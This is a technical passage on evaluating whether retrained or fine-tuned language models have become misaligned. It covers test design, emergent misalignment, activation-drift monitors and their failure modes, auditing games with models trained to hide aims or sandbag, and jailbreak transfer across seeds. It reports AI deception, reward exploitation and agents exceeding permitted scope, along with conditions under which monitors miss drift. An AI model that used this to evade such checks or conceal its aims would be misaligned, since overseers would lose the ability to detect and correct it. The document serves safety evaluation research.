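The evaluator should first write down the intended rule and at least one other rule that would have done equally well in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. The test needs situations where the evaluator's rules lead to different behaviour.

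The coding agent described earlier may edit only files inside its project folder. If the quickest way to make the software pass its tests was a change inside the folder in every training task, the agent could have learned either to stay inside the folder or to take the quickest route.

| Test situation | Agent that stays inside the folder | Agent that takes the quickest route | Agent that has lost the skill |
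|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest fix is inside | Makes the quick fix | Makes the quick fix | Fails |
| Quickest fix is outside, slower fix is inside | Makes the slower fix | Edits outside | Fails |
| Only fix is outside | Stops and reports | Edits outside | May also stop |

The second situation is the most informative because each agent behaves differently in it. Repeating the first situation doesn't help the evaluator separate the two rules, and the third doesn't distinguish obedience from inability. As before, the agent should also be able to state the restriction.

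D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test. A stratified test compares performance across groups of inputs, such as different programming languages. A shifted test uses inputs that differ from the training data in a specified way. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks how the output changes. For the coding agent, a contrastive test could present the same task twice and change only where the quickest fix is located. If the agent succeeds both times but goes outside the folder in the second version, a lack of skill is unlikely to explain it.

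The evaluator should compare models item by item instead of by total score. Suppose an old and a new agent behave differently on 20 tasks, with the new one breaking the rule on 17 and the old one on the other 3. If each agent were equally likely to be the one that broke the rule, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. So these two agents very probably differ, but the calculation doesn't show that they differ more than two training runs that vary only in their random seed.

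Testing whether networks trained with the same recipe behave alike requires multiple runs, and the evaluator should report every run's result instead of an average. A handful of runs will reveal a common split but will probably miss a rare outlier. If one seed in 512 produces an unusual agent, ten runs have about a 2% chance of including one, and it would take around 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance. To judge whether one particular model is safe to use, it makes more sense to test that model with more prompts than to train more networks.

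### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a model breaks the rule on a fraction q of prompts of a certain kind. The chance that it passes n independent prompts in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300,

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A model that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 prompts in a test. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 prompts can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a test of n prompts with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

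| Independent prompts, no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Up to 9.5% |
| 300 | Up to 1.0% |
| 3,000 | Up to 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Up to 0.01% |

Even if the old and new models both pass all 300 prompts, either could still fail up to about 1% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that they are equally safe. At a 1% failure rate, a model would fail about 10,000 times in a million such prompts.

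The prompts also have to be independent. If an evaluator writes ten scenarios and rephrases each one 30 times, a model that handles one version of a scenario will probably handle the others too. In the worst case, the 300 prompts provide no more information than ten, and a failure rate of up to 26% remains possible. Sampling several answers to one prompt has the same limitation, although it helps estimate how often the model fails on that prompt.

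The 1% limit applies only to prompts like those tested. The standard test McCoy and colleagues used had 9,815 examples but could not distinguish a model that got 0% of the swapped sentences right from one that got 66%. A few dozen swapped sentences would have been enough to tell the two models apart.

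## Testing for changes linked to harmful behaviour

Behavioural tests cover only some situations, so it helps to know which internal changes tend to accompany harmful behaviour. Researchers have studied this most closely in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on harmful data from a narrow area makes it behave badly in general.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). The same code had little effect if the training data presented it as serving an educational purpose (Kaplan, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). So the model seems to have generalised from the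 apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in many other settings in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Incorrect advice in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. When a user needed money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a set of written answers, so they suspect that training draws on a representation of misaligned behaviour that the model already has. If so, an evaluator could locate that representation in the original model and check whether fine-tuning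 has moved the model towards it.

### Extracting a direction for a trait

The usual way to find a direction for a trait is to compare a model's activations under opposite instructions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits. For harmlessness, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling the model to be safe, and five telling it to disregard safety. They paired each prompt with 30 everyday questions and recorded the activations at the last token before the model's answer, which gave 150 vectors on each side. The direction d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

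d = (mean with the trait − mean against it) / length of that difference

To measure drift, they ran the model on neutral prompts before and after fine-tuning and averaged the activations each time. The drift along d is

(mean after − mean before)·d

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their average activations are (4, 3) on the safe prompts and (1, −1) on the unsafe ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). If the average activation on neutral prompts moves from (2, 2) to (1, 1.5), the score along d falls from 2.8 to 1.8, a drift of −1. A move of (0.8, −0.6) would leave the score unchanged because it is at right angles to d.

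Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as evil. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chen's group compared activations under evil and kind system prompts. Chen's group found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along these vectors, and argued that such shifts can account for emergent misalignment.

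### Monitoring seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues used seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted these directions separately from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) and kept the directions fixed during fine-tuning. At each checkpoint, they used 115 neutral prompts to measure drift along all seven.

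They then fine-tuned copies of each model on four datasets (insecure code, a mostly benign mixture with some harmful requests, bad medical advice and school mathematics) and measured how often each checkpoint gave misaligned answers. Using these results, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven drifts. The monitor flags a checkpoint when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

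They tested it on 468 checkpoints from 36 fine-tuning runs on three new datasets. It missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints whose measured rate exceeded 6% (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 others (2.0%). The probability that a flagged model is misaligned depends on how common misaligned models are, as well as on these error rates.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
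|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along the main axis of the seven-trait space | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The miss rate depended on the choice of directions. Seven directions for traits unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

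The headline figures depend partly on the use of a random forest. Two other methods, fitted to the same seven drifts, flagged 11.6% and 21.1% of the safe checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole runs to estimate the uncertainty. The 95% ranges were 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms.

The monitor rarely gives advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the measured rate crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. Its main use is to help developers decide, using few resources, when to run a full behavioural test.

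### Harmless training that causes the same drift

In the main test, only the 12 runs trained on number sequences stayed below the threshold throughout, and they caused little drift. The test therefore provides little evidence about harmless training that causes a lot of drift.

To fill this gap, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question. They fine-tuned each model on one set of answers or the other, with the same settings. The dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the safe answers at most 0.46%. But the safe answers also changed the models' internals, causing drift 72% as large as the dangerous answers did in LLaMA and 65% as large in Qwen. The monitor still distinguished the two conditions well, missing 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of the safe ones.

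The direction of the drift can be as misleading as its size. Across the calibration runs, one axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the seven drifts. Movement along this axis mostly means lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. Overlap between the seven directions explains some of this pattern, but random changes of the same size would rarely have put more than 54.5% of the variation on one axis.

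In LLaMA and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the model in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, differing only in distance. Both had a cosine of about 0.98 to the main axis. An evaluator who saw a model drift towards "less harmless, more power-seeking" could therefore easily mistake the effect of mathematics training for misalignment.

Distance along the axis isn't enough to determine how misaligned a model is, either. Two LLaMA runs moved almost equally far along it, but the misalignment rate was 4.0% for the one trained on insecure code and 29.2% for the one trained on subtle misinformation. The runs had different profiles across the seven traits, which the single distance measure didn't capture.

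Nghiem and colleagues describe the seven trait directions as a joint coordinate system, not as separate measures of honesty, sycophancy and so on, so the trait names shouldn't be taken too literally. When they removed traits one at a time, a monitor using honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, and the traits that mattered most differed from model to model.

The monitor also needs recalibration when conditions change.

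| Conditions | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| As calibrated | 1.8% |
| Trait prompts reworded | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning that updates all the weights, instead of LoRA | About 22% |
| A larger Qwen model (14 billion parameters), monitor not refitted | 100% |
| The same model, monitor refitted | 16.4% |

It also failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibration did not make it reliable. This is probably because it measures change from the starting model, and these models needed to change less. A small drift is therefore reassuring only if the starting model was aligned.

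### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan applied the published monitoring code to two models fine-tuned on medical advice, varying the share of the advice that was harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal readings and the answers shifted together as the harmful share rose. In Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, the internal readings also moved steadily, but even when 75% of the advice was harmful, the answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. The answers changed noticeably only when the harmful share reached 90%.

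Kaplan then switched off the reasoning in the same fine-tuned models, and their answers shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice. The reasoning looked about as well aligned as the answers, so it did not seem to conceal bad intentions. Even a reasoning phase filled with meaningless text appeared to hide some of the shift, although Kaplan is less certain about that estimate.

The experiment covers only one small reasoning model, but it is a good reason not to dismiss an internal change just because the model's answers look normal. If a developer or user might turn reasoning off, the evaluator should also test the model with reasoning off.

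### Ordinary training on mathematics and code

Training that contains nothing harmful can change alignment too. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* compared two ways of teaching four small models mathematics and programming. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example solutions, changed alignment scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers changed them by 1.53 points. Supervised fine-tuning improved alignment about as often as it worsened it.

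For seven traits, the paper also measured how far apart the model kept examples that did and did not express the trait:

separation ratio = distance between the two averages after training / distance before

A ratio below 1 means that training has blurred the distinction. Changes in this ratio tracked changes in behaviour, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value. The correlation was positive for some traits (+0.81 for refusal) and negative for others (−0.95 for power-seeking). The paper suggests that some directions may encode the absence of a behaviour, or that the behavioural score runs the opposite way. An evaluator therefore has to establish the sign from behavioural tests before using a shrinking ratio to judge whether the model has got better or worse.

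Behaviour also did not track internal change over time. During supervised fine-tuning, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, got worse and then partly recovered, while the model's representations kept moving further from those of the original.

### How much the harmful behaviour varies

Harmful training data doesn't reliably produce a misaligned model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models separately on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each, and compared how well aligned their answers were. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, gave significantly less aligned answers after training on insecure code with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed.

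Whether a model counted as consistent depended partly on statistical significance. On a ten-point scale, the gap for Qwen3-235B was 1.02 with one seed and 1.21 with the other, which counted as consistent. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gaps were 0.99, which was not significant, and 2.06. The two models' smaller gaps were nearly the same. Still, Llama's gap roughly doubled when only the seed changed, and two seeds are too few to show the full range. So finding no misalignment after fine-tuning a model once on suspicious data doesn't show that the data is safe.

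Models that became misaligned had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Two checkpoints from the same run could therefore be about equally good at the task, with only the later one misaligned.

The type of data may explain why Nghiem and colleagues found misalignment in much smaller models, since most of their dangerous runs used harmful advice rather than insecure code.

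Models that misbehave equally often may misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured changes in eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They then asked all 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions most often used in studies of emergent misalignment. Among pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 is the worst possible result. Fine-tuning on one set of misaligned mathematics answers produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but raised deception by 0.31.

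Each fine-tuning used only one seed, so these results don't show how much the pattern of behaviour varies between seeds. They do show a weakness in any monitor that predicts one overall rate, as the seven-trait monitor does. Such a monitor could predict that rate very accurately and still miss a model that had become deceptive without giving openly harmful answers. Nghiem and colleagues partly addressed this concern by checking their monitor against a second test covering seven traits, and the two agreed 96.4% of the time.

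### Whether misaligned models share a direction

If every misaligned model moved in the same internal direction, an evaluator could find that direction once and look for it in every later version. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 for something close to such a shared direction. They used average differences in activations to extract a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. Directions from different training datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

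Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and, from its 2.1 million features, selected 1,000 that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model misbehaved. Ten features stood out, and they called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, whether the training data was bad advice or insecure code. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

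Li and colleagues think the apparent agreement depends on the format of the training data. They used Soligo's method to extract directions from models trained on a wider mix of formats. In some cases they changed only the format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code that returned the same recommendations.

| Base model | Training data of the two fine-tuned versions | Average cosine |
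|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code version instead raised it to 15.28%, so an evaluator who assumed that both versions shared the same direction could have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

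The two sides measured different things. An average difference contains everything that distinguishes one set of activations from another, including style and format, while a sparse autoencoder tries to separate these components. Suppose one model's direction is m + 3a and another's is m + 3c, where m is a shared component for misalignment, a reflects advice, c reflects code, and all three have length 1 and are at right angles. The cosine between the two directions is

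1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

so two models could share a misalignment component and still have almost unrelated average differences.

This could reconcile the low cosines with the toxic persona feature, but it doesn't explain why removing the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse. That result comes from one pair of fine-tuned models and wasn't compared with removing a random direction, so some of the effect could come from general disruption. The base models also differ, since the OpenAI evidence that code and advice share a feature comes from GPT-4o and the contrary evidence comes from two open models with 32 billion parameters.

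Nghiem and colleagues found that their main axis is stable across datasets, including insecure code, but harmless mathematics training also moved two of their models along it. Finding the same direction in several misaligned models is therefore not enough to call it a misalignment direction. The direction should also fail to appear after matched harmless training.

Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that these models have adopted a general evil persona. They found that a fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, and they conclude that the two conditions are fundamentally different.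 But the individual correlations for the models told to be evil ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and Olmo's was about the same whether it had been fine-tuned or told to be evil.

The link with distance has some independent support. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations on unrelated test prompts in much the same directions as on the training prompts. The link is also useful in practice, because an evaluator who knows the fine-tuning data can start with test prompts that the original model represents similarly to that data.

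The evidence suggests that models fine-tuned from the same original on similar data often share a direction, but nobody has shown that all misaligned models do. An evaluator should try directions from several kinds of harmful training, and shouldn't treat the absence of one as proof that a model is safe.

### Why a direction doesn't carry over to another network

All of these comparisons are between a model and versions fine-tuned from it. A direction from one network can't be reused directly in a separately trained one, because their neurons don't correspond. In the earlier two-neuron example, harmlessness lay along (0.6, 0.8). A network trained from another seed might have the same geometry rotated by 90 degrees, which would put harmlessness along (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0, so the first network's direction would give no information about harmlessness in the second.

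The evaluator therefore has two options. One is to fit a map between the two activation spaces on a set of shared inputs, use it to convert the direction, and check on new inputs that the converted direction still distinguishes examples with the trait from those without it. This check is essential because, as the experiments with stitched networks showed, a linear map can connect things that don't correspond.

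Extracting the direction again from the new network with the same prompts is usually simpler, and Nghiem and colleagues did this for each of their models. The evaluator can then check whether each network has drifted from its own starting point. Raw scores still aren't comparable across networks, because activations in their models differed in size by a factor of about 80. Dividing by the typical activation size helps, but it isn't always enough, as the unfitted monitor's failure on the larger Qwen model shows.

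These studies can therefore help judge whether fine-tuning has moved a model away from its earlier version. They don't show that a model retrained from scratch is misaligned when its activations score differently on the old model's directions. Heavy fine-tuning could also change what a direction represents, so it is worth extracting the direction again from the fine-tuned model and checking that it still agrees with the original.

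### Adding and removing the direction

To test whether a direction causes harmful behaviour or only tracks it, the evaluator changes the activations while the model is running and sees whether its behaviour changes. For an activation vector h and a direction d of length 1, the two basic operations are

adding: h + αd

removing: h − (h·d)d

where α sets the strength. In the two-neuron example, the fine-tuned model's average activation was (1, 1.5), with a score of 1.8 along d. Removing the direction gives (−0.08, 0.06), which has a score of 0. But the original model's score was 2.8, not 0, so complete removal does more than undo the fine-tuning. Adding 1.0 × d instead gives (1.6, 2.3) and restores the score to exactly 2.8. That is a fairer test of whether the drift caused the change in behaviour.

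A full test might go as follows:

1. Extract the direction from one set of prompts and keep a separate set for testing.
2. Confirm that the fine-tuned model has moved along the direction, and by more than matched harmless fine-tuning moves it.
3. Shift the original model's activations along the direction by the same amount, then by more, and measure how often it misbehaves.
4. Shift the fine-tuned model's activations back, and check whether the misbehaviour declines.
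5. Measure coherence, refusals and ordinary skills each time. Wang and colleagues used only strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.
6. Repeat the shifts with random directions, and with directions for unrelated traits such as verbosity, using changes of the same size.
7. Have someone, or another model, score the answers without knowing which condition produced them.

| Shifting the original model towards the drift | Shifting the fine-tuned model back | Likely interpretation |
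|---|---|---|
| Causes misbehaviour | Reduces it | The drift along this direction helps cause the misbehaviour |
| Causes misbehaviour | Has little effect | The direction can cause misbehaviour, but the fine-tuned model has another route to it |
| Has little effect | Reduces misbehaviour | The drift contributes, but only together with other changes |
| Has little effect | Has little effect | The direction is probably just a marker, or the evaluator chose the wrong layer |

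Comparison with random directions matters most when the results look convincing, because pushing a model's activations hard enough in almost any direction can disrupt its usual refusals. A model that answers incoherently may also appear to have stopped misbehaving. An effect is good evidence that the drift itself is harmful only if it is much larger than the effect of the random directions and the model's ordinary skills remain intact.

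## Deciding how much a difference counts as evidence of misalignment

A finding is evidence of misalignment if it is more probable in a misaligned model than in a sound one, meaning one that isn't misaligned. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | misaligned) / P(finding | sound)

To use it, the evaluator turns the starting probability into odds, so that 1% becomes 1 to 99, and multiplies:

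odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds of misalignment unchanged, however dramatic the finding looks. Both examples below use an assumed misalignment rate of 1% among retrained models.

Suppose the similarity between an old and a new model falls below some level in 50% of misaligned retrainings and 40% of sound ones (these percentages are invented too). The ratio is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, so a result below that level raises the odds of misalignment to 1.25 to 99, and the probability only from 1% to about 1.2%.

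Now suppose an alarm misses 1.8% of misaligned models and flags 2.0% of sound ones, as the seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues did with fine-tuning checkpoints. The ratio is 98.2/2.0, or about 49, and the probability rises to about 33%. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would be misaligned. The alarm would flag about 98 of those and 198 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be sound, even though the alarm classifies 98% of all models correctly.

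The starting probability matters just as much. After the same alarm, a model has about a 5% chance of being misaligned if one in a thousand such models is, and about an 85% chance if one in ten is. An evaluator who knows that the fine-tuning data contained bad medical advice should start with a higher probability than one who knows only that the seed changed.

We can multiply the likelihood ratios from several findings only if the findings are independent among misaligned models and among sound ones. Two independent alarms with a ratio of 49 each would raise the probability of misalignment from 1% to 96%. Two monitors that read the same layer will probably make mistakes on the same models, so the second alarm adds much less evidence.

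### Why published error rates may not carry over

Sampling error alone leaves a wide range for both the likelihood ratio and the probability after an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues give 95% ranges for misses and false alarms. At the pessimistic ends of those ranges, the ratio is 22 and the probability is 18%. At the optimistic ends, the ratio is 249 and the probability is 72%.

The choice of sound models for the test is a bigger problem. All five of the monitor's false alarms came from fine-tuning runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings. The 12 runs that stayed below the danger threshold produced no false alarms, but even if those runs were fully independent, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false alarm rate of up to 22%. At that rate, the ratio would be about 4.4 and an alarm would raise the probability to only about 4%.

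Distance seemed to work well in the same test, where an alarm based only on the total size of the change in activations flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints and caught 76% of dangerous ones, a ratio of 38. But the test included little harmless training that changes activations a lot. Kaplan found that fine-tuning one model on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading without making its behaviour less aligned, and that this shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content. Retraining with a different seed changed some readings by about 20% of the full shift, while choosing different test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%, so error bars that reflect only the choice of prompts are too narrow.

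Miss rates depend on which misaligned models are used to calibrate the monitor. When Nghiem and colleagues left the harmful-advice datasets out of calibration, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. This rose to 68.0% when they removed the extreme-sports data, which was then the only set that made all four models misaligned. They make no claim about deliberately hidden backdoors or models that behave differently when tested.

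Whether a model counts as "misaligned" depends on which questions are used to test for it. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the misalignment rate was 6% on 48 pre-registered questions and 20% on a selected set. A monitor that is accurate by one set of questions could therefore be poor by the other.

An evaluator can measure the false alarm rate on a new model by fine-tuning it several times on harmless data. The miss rate is harder to measure because doing so requires examples of the kind of misalignment in question, and nobody may know what that misalignment would look like.

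### Sorting changes into three groups

A change counts as evidence of misalignment if it lies outside the seed baseline, the model uses it to produce its outputs, and it leads to behaviour the developers did not intend. Many changes meet only one or two of these conditions.

| Change | Group | Check that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in two separately trained models don't match | Expected from seed alone | Ambiguous if other pairs of seeds match much better |
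| Similarity score is within the range for repeated runs | Expected from seed alone | Ambiguous if this model breaks a stated rule more often than the other runs |
| Only one of two sparse autoencoders finds a feature | Expected from seed alone | Ambiguous if new autoencoder seeds keep finding it in one model and not the other |
| Distance is larger than any between repeated runs | Ambiguous | Expected if further runs reach the same distance; evidence if reversing the change reduces unintended behaviour |
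| An old probe for a safety concept fails on a retrained model | Ambiguous | Expected if probes also fail between ordinary seeds and a newly trained probe works |
| Fine-tuning moves a model in a "less harmless" direction | Ambiguous | Evidence if matched harmless training doesn't do this and moving the model back reduces harmful answers |
| A change outside the baseline causes rule-breaking when added to the old model, and removing it from the new model reduces rule-breaking | Evidence | Ambiguous if random directions have the same effect or ordinary skills fail too |

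A change that the seed alone can explain may still be unacceptable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model repeatedly on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A developer might well reject both models, even though the gap is no sign that one run acquired a different aim.

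### Models that hide an aim

The sorting table relies on unintended behaviour, so it could fail with a model that has a hidden aim but behaves well in every test. Internal evidence might then be the only kind available, and a large unexplained change should arguably count as stronger evidence of misalignment.

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams who didn't know this hidden aim to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). No measure of distance between two networks could have identified the aim by itself.

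Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made as many as ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time.

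One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this bias in one version in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder picked out features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. The content of the features was the useful evidence, because a low similarity score would have shown that the model had changed but not what to ask it.

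The most successful method overall, however, worked without access to activations. A second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and this found the behaviour 58.0% of the time. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse on average with internal tools than with conversation alone. But in another audit that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, so neither approach can safely replace the other.

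Examining what differs between two models can be informative. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. That agent identified the topic of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The method may not work as well outside the laboratory, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while an aim that emerged during ordinary training could be more diffuse.

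The possibility of hidden aims is a good reason to inspect a model's internals, but it doesn't make a large distance between two runs' representations stronger evidence of misalignment. If sound retrainings produce large distances about as often as retrainings with hidden aims do, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Random changes that accumulate

According to the alignment drift hypothesis, many modifications that were not meant to change a model's aims could gradually erode its alignment. Each change might look like ordinary variation, so an evaluator who judged them one by one would not object to any of them.

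The arithmetic behind this worry is sound. Suppose each modification shifts a model's alignment score by an independent random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. After n modifications, the standard deviation of the total shift is

σ√n

After 100 modifications, the difference from the original is 10σ, even though each version differs from the previous one by only about σ. The evaluator should therefore compare each new version with both the original and its predecessor.

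*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar model by Lam and colleagues for agents that keep learning from experience. Without active correction, the agents' behaviour spreads out at a rate proportional to the variance of their experience. The simulations suggest significant divergence after about 1,000 interactions, a figure the survey treats as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

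This kind of random drift grows without limit only if nothing corrects it. If each round of training corrected a tenth of the accumulated deviation, the standard deviation would level off at about 2.3σ. Developers also select which versions to release, but this limits only the changes that their tests measure. Other changes can keep accumulating, and selecting models that look well behaved could favour ones that conceal their faults.

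Random drift also has no preferred direction, so on a single scale from bad to good, half the models would end up better than they began. Concluding that drift usually makes models worse requires a further assumption, such as that good behaviour occupies a small region that most random paths eventually leave.

Other arguments replace chance with a steady push. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* describes a paper in which selection pressures shape the behaviour of AI systems, so that the more influence these systems have over a shared environment, the less beneficent they tend to become. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment as a stock that changes over time:

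rate of change of alignment = base alignment − η × measurability gap

The measurability gap is the difference between what an AI agent can measure and optimise and what people can verify. The economic model assumes that alignment decays as this gap widens, at a rate set by η, but this is not an empirical finding.

The measured effects of fine-tuning are partly systematic and partly random. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, though how much varied with the random seed. If the changes had been purely random, some models would have become safer. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* also found a pattern, with safety, factuality and controllability often among the most vulnerable areas. A penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of the original aligned model partly reduced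 the damage.

Successive commercial releases don't consistently become more vulnerable to attack. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases over two phases. The success rate of attacks rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Developers change many things between releases, including safety training, so this comparison doesn't directly test random drift.

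The hypothesis justifies keeping the original model as a fixed reference and repeating the full set of behavioural tests from time to time. But it doesn't make growing representational distance evidence of misalignment, because harmless random changes accumulate too.

### Whether chance early in training can settle a model's goals

Training is path-dependent if the details of the process, such as the order in which a model learns things, affect how the finished model behaves. Suppose the coding agent described earlier learns to take the quickest route before it learns to stay inside its project folder. If the first rule works, nothing pushes the agent to learn the second. With a different seed, it might have learned to stay inside the folder instead. Tracing the difference to the seed would then not be reassuring, because the seed would have determined the agent's goal.

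If training is only weakly path-dependent, models reach much the same solution whatever they learn first, and late changes may wipe out early features. Strong path dependence would make checks in the middle of training more informative about the final model, but other runs a poor guide to it. Weak path dependence would tend to do the reverse, although consistency within a run need not come at the expense of consistency across runs.

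The best evidence that chance in pretraining affects safety comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. They took models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 selections of data with three seeds each. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different seeds, which produced 150 models. For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they measured how often each model failed to refuse, then correlated these rates between models.

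| What differed between the two models | Average correlation of failures |
|---|---|
| Only the seed of the later safety training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| The pretraining seed and the pretraining data | 0.779 |

These correlations are corrected for sampling noise. Changing the pretraining run therefore affected which jailbreaks worked much more than also changing the data did. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in just 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed on their own hardware, the new models matched the original only slightly more closely than models from other seeds did.

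An evaluator therefore can't assume that jailbreak tests on an old model cover a retrained one, even if the recipe is identical. But the result doesn't show that seeds determine goals. A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and failing to refuse a particular prompt is not the same as pursuing an unintended aim. How often the models failed, as opposed to which prompts they failed on, depended more on the choice of data, which accounted for 49% of the variance, than on the pretraining run, which accounted for 32%.

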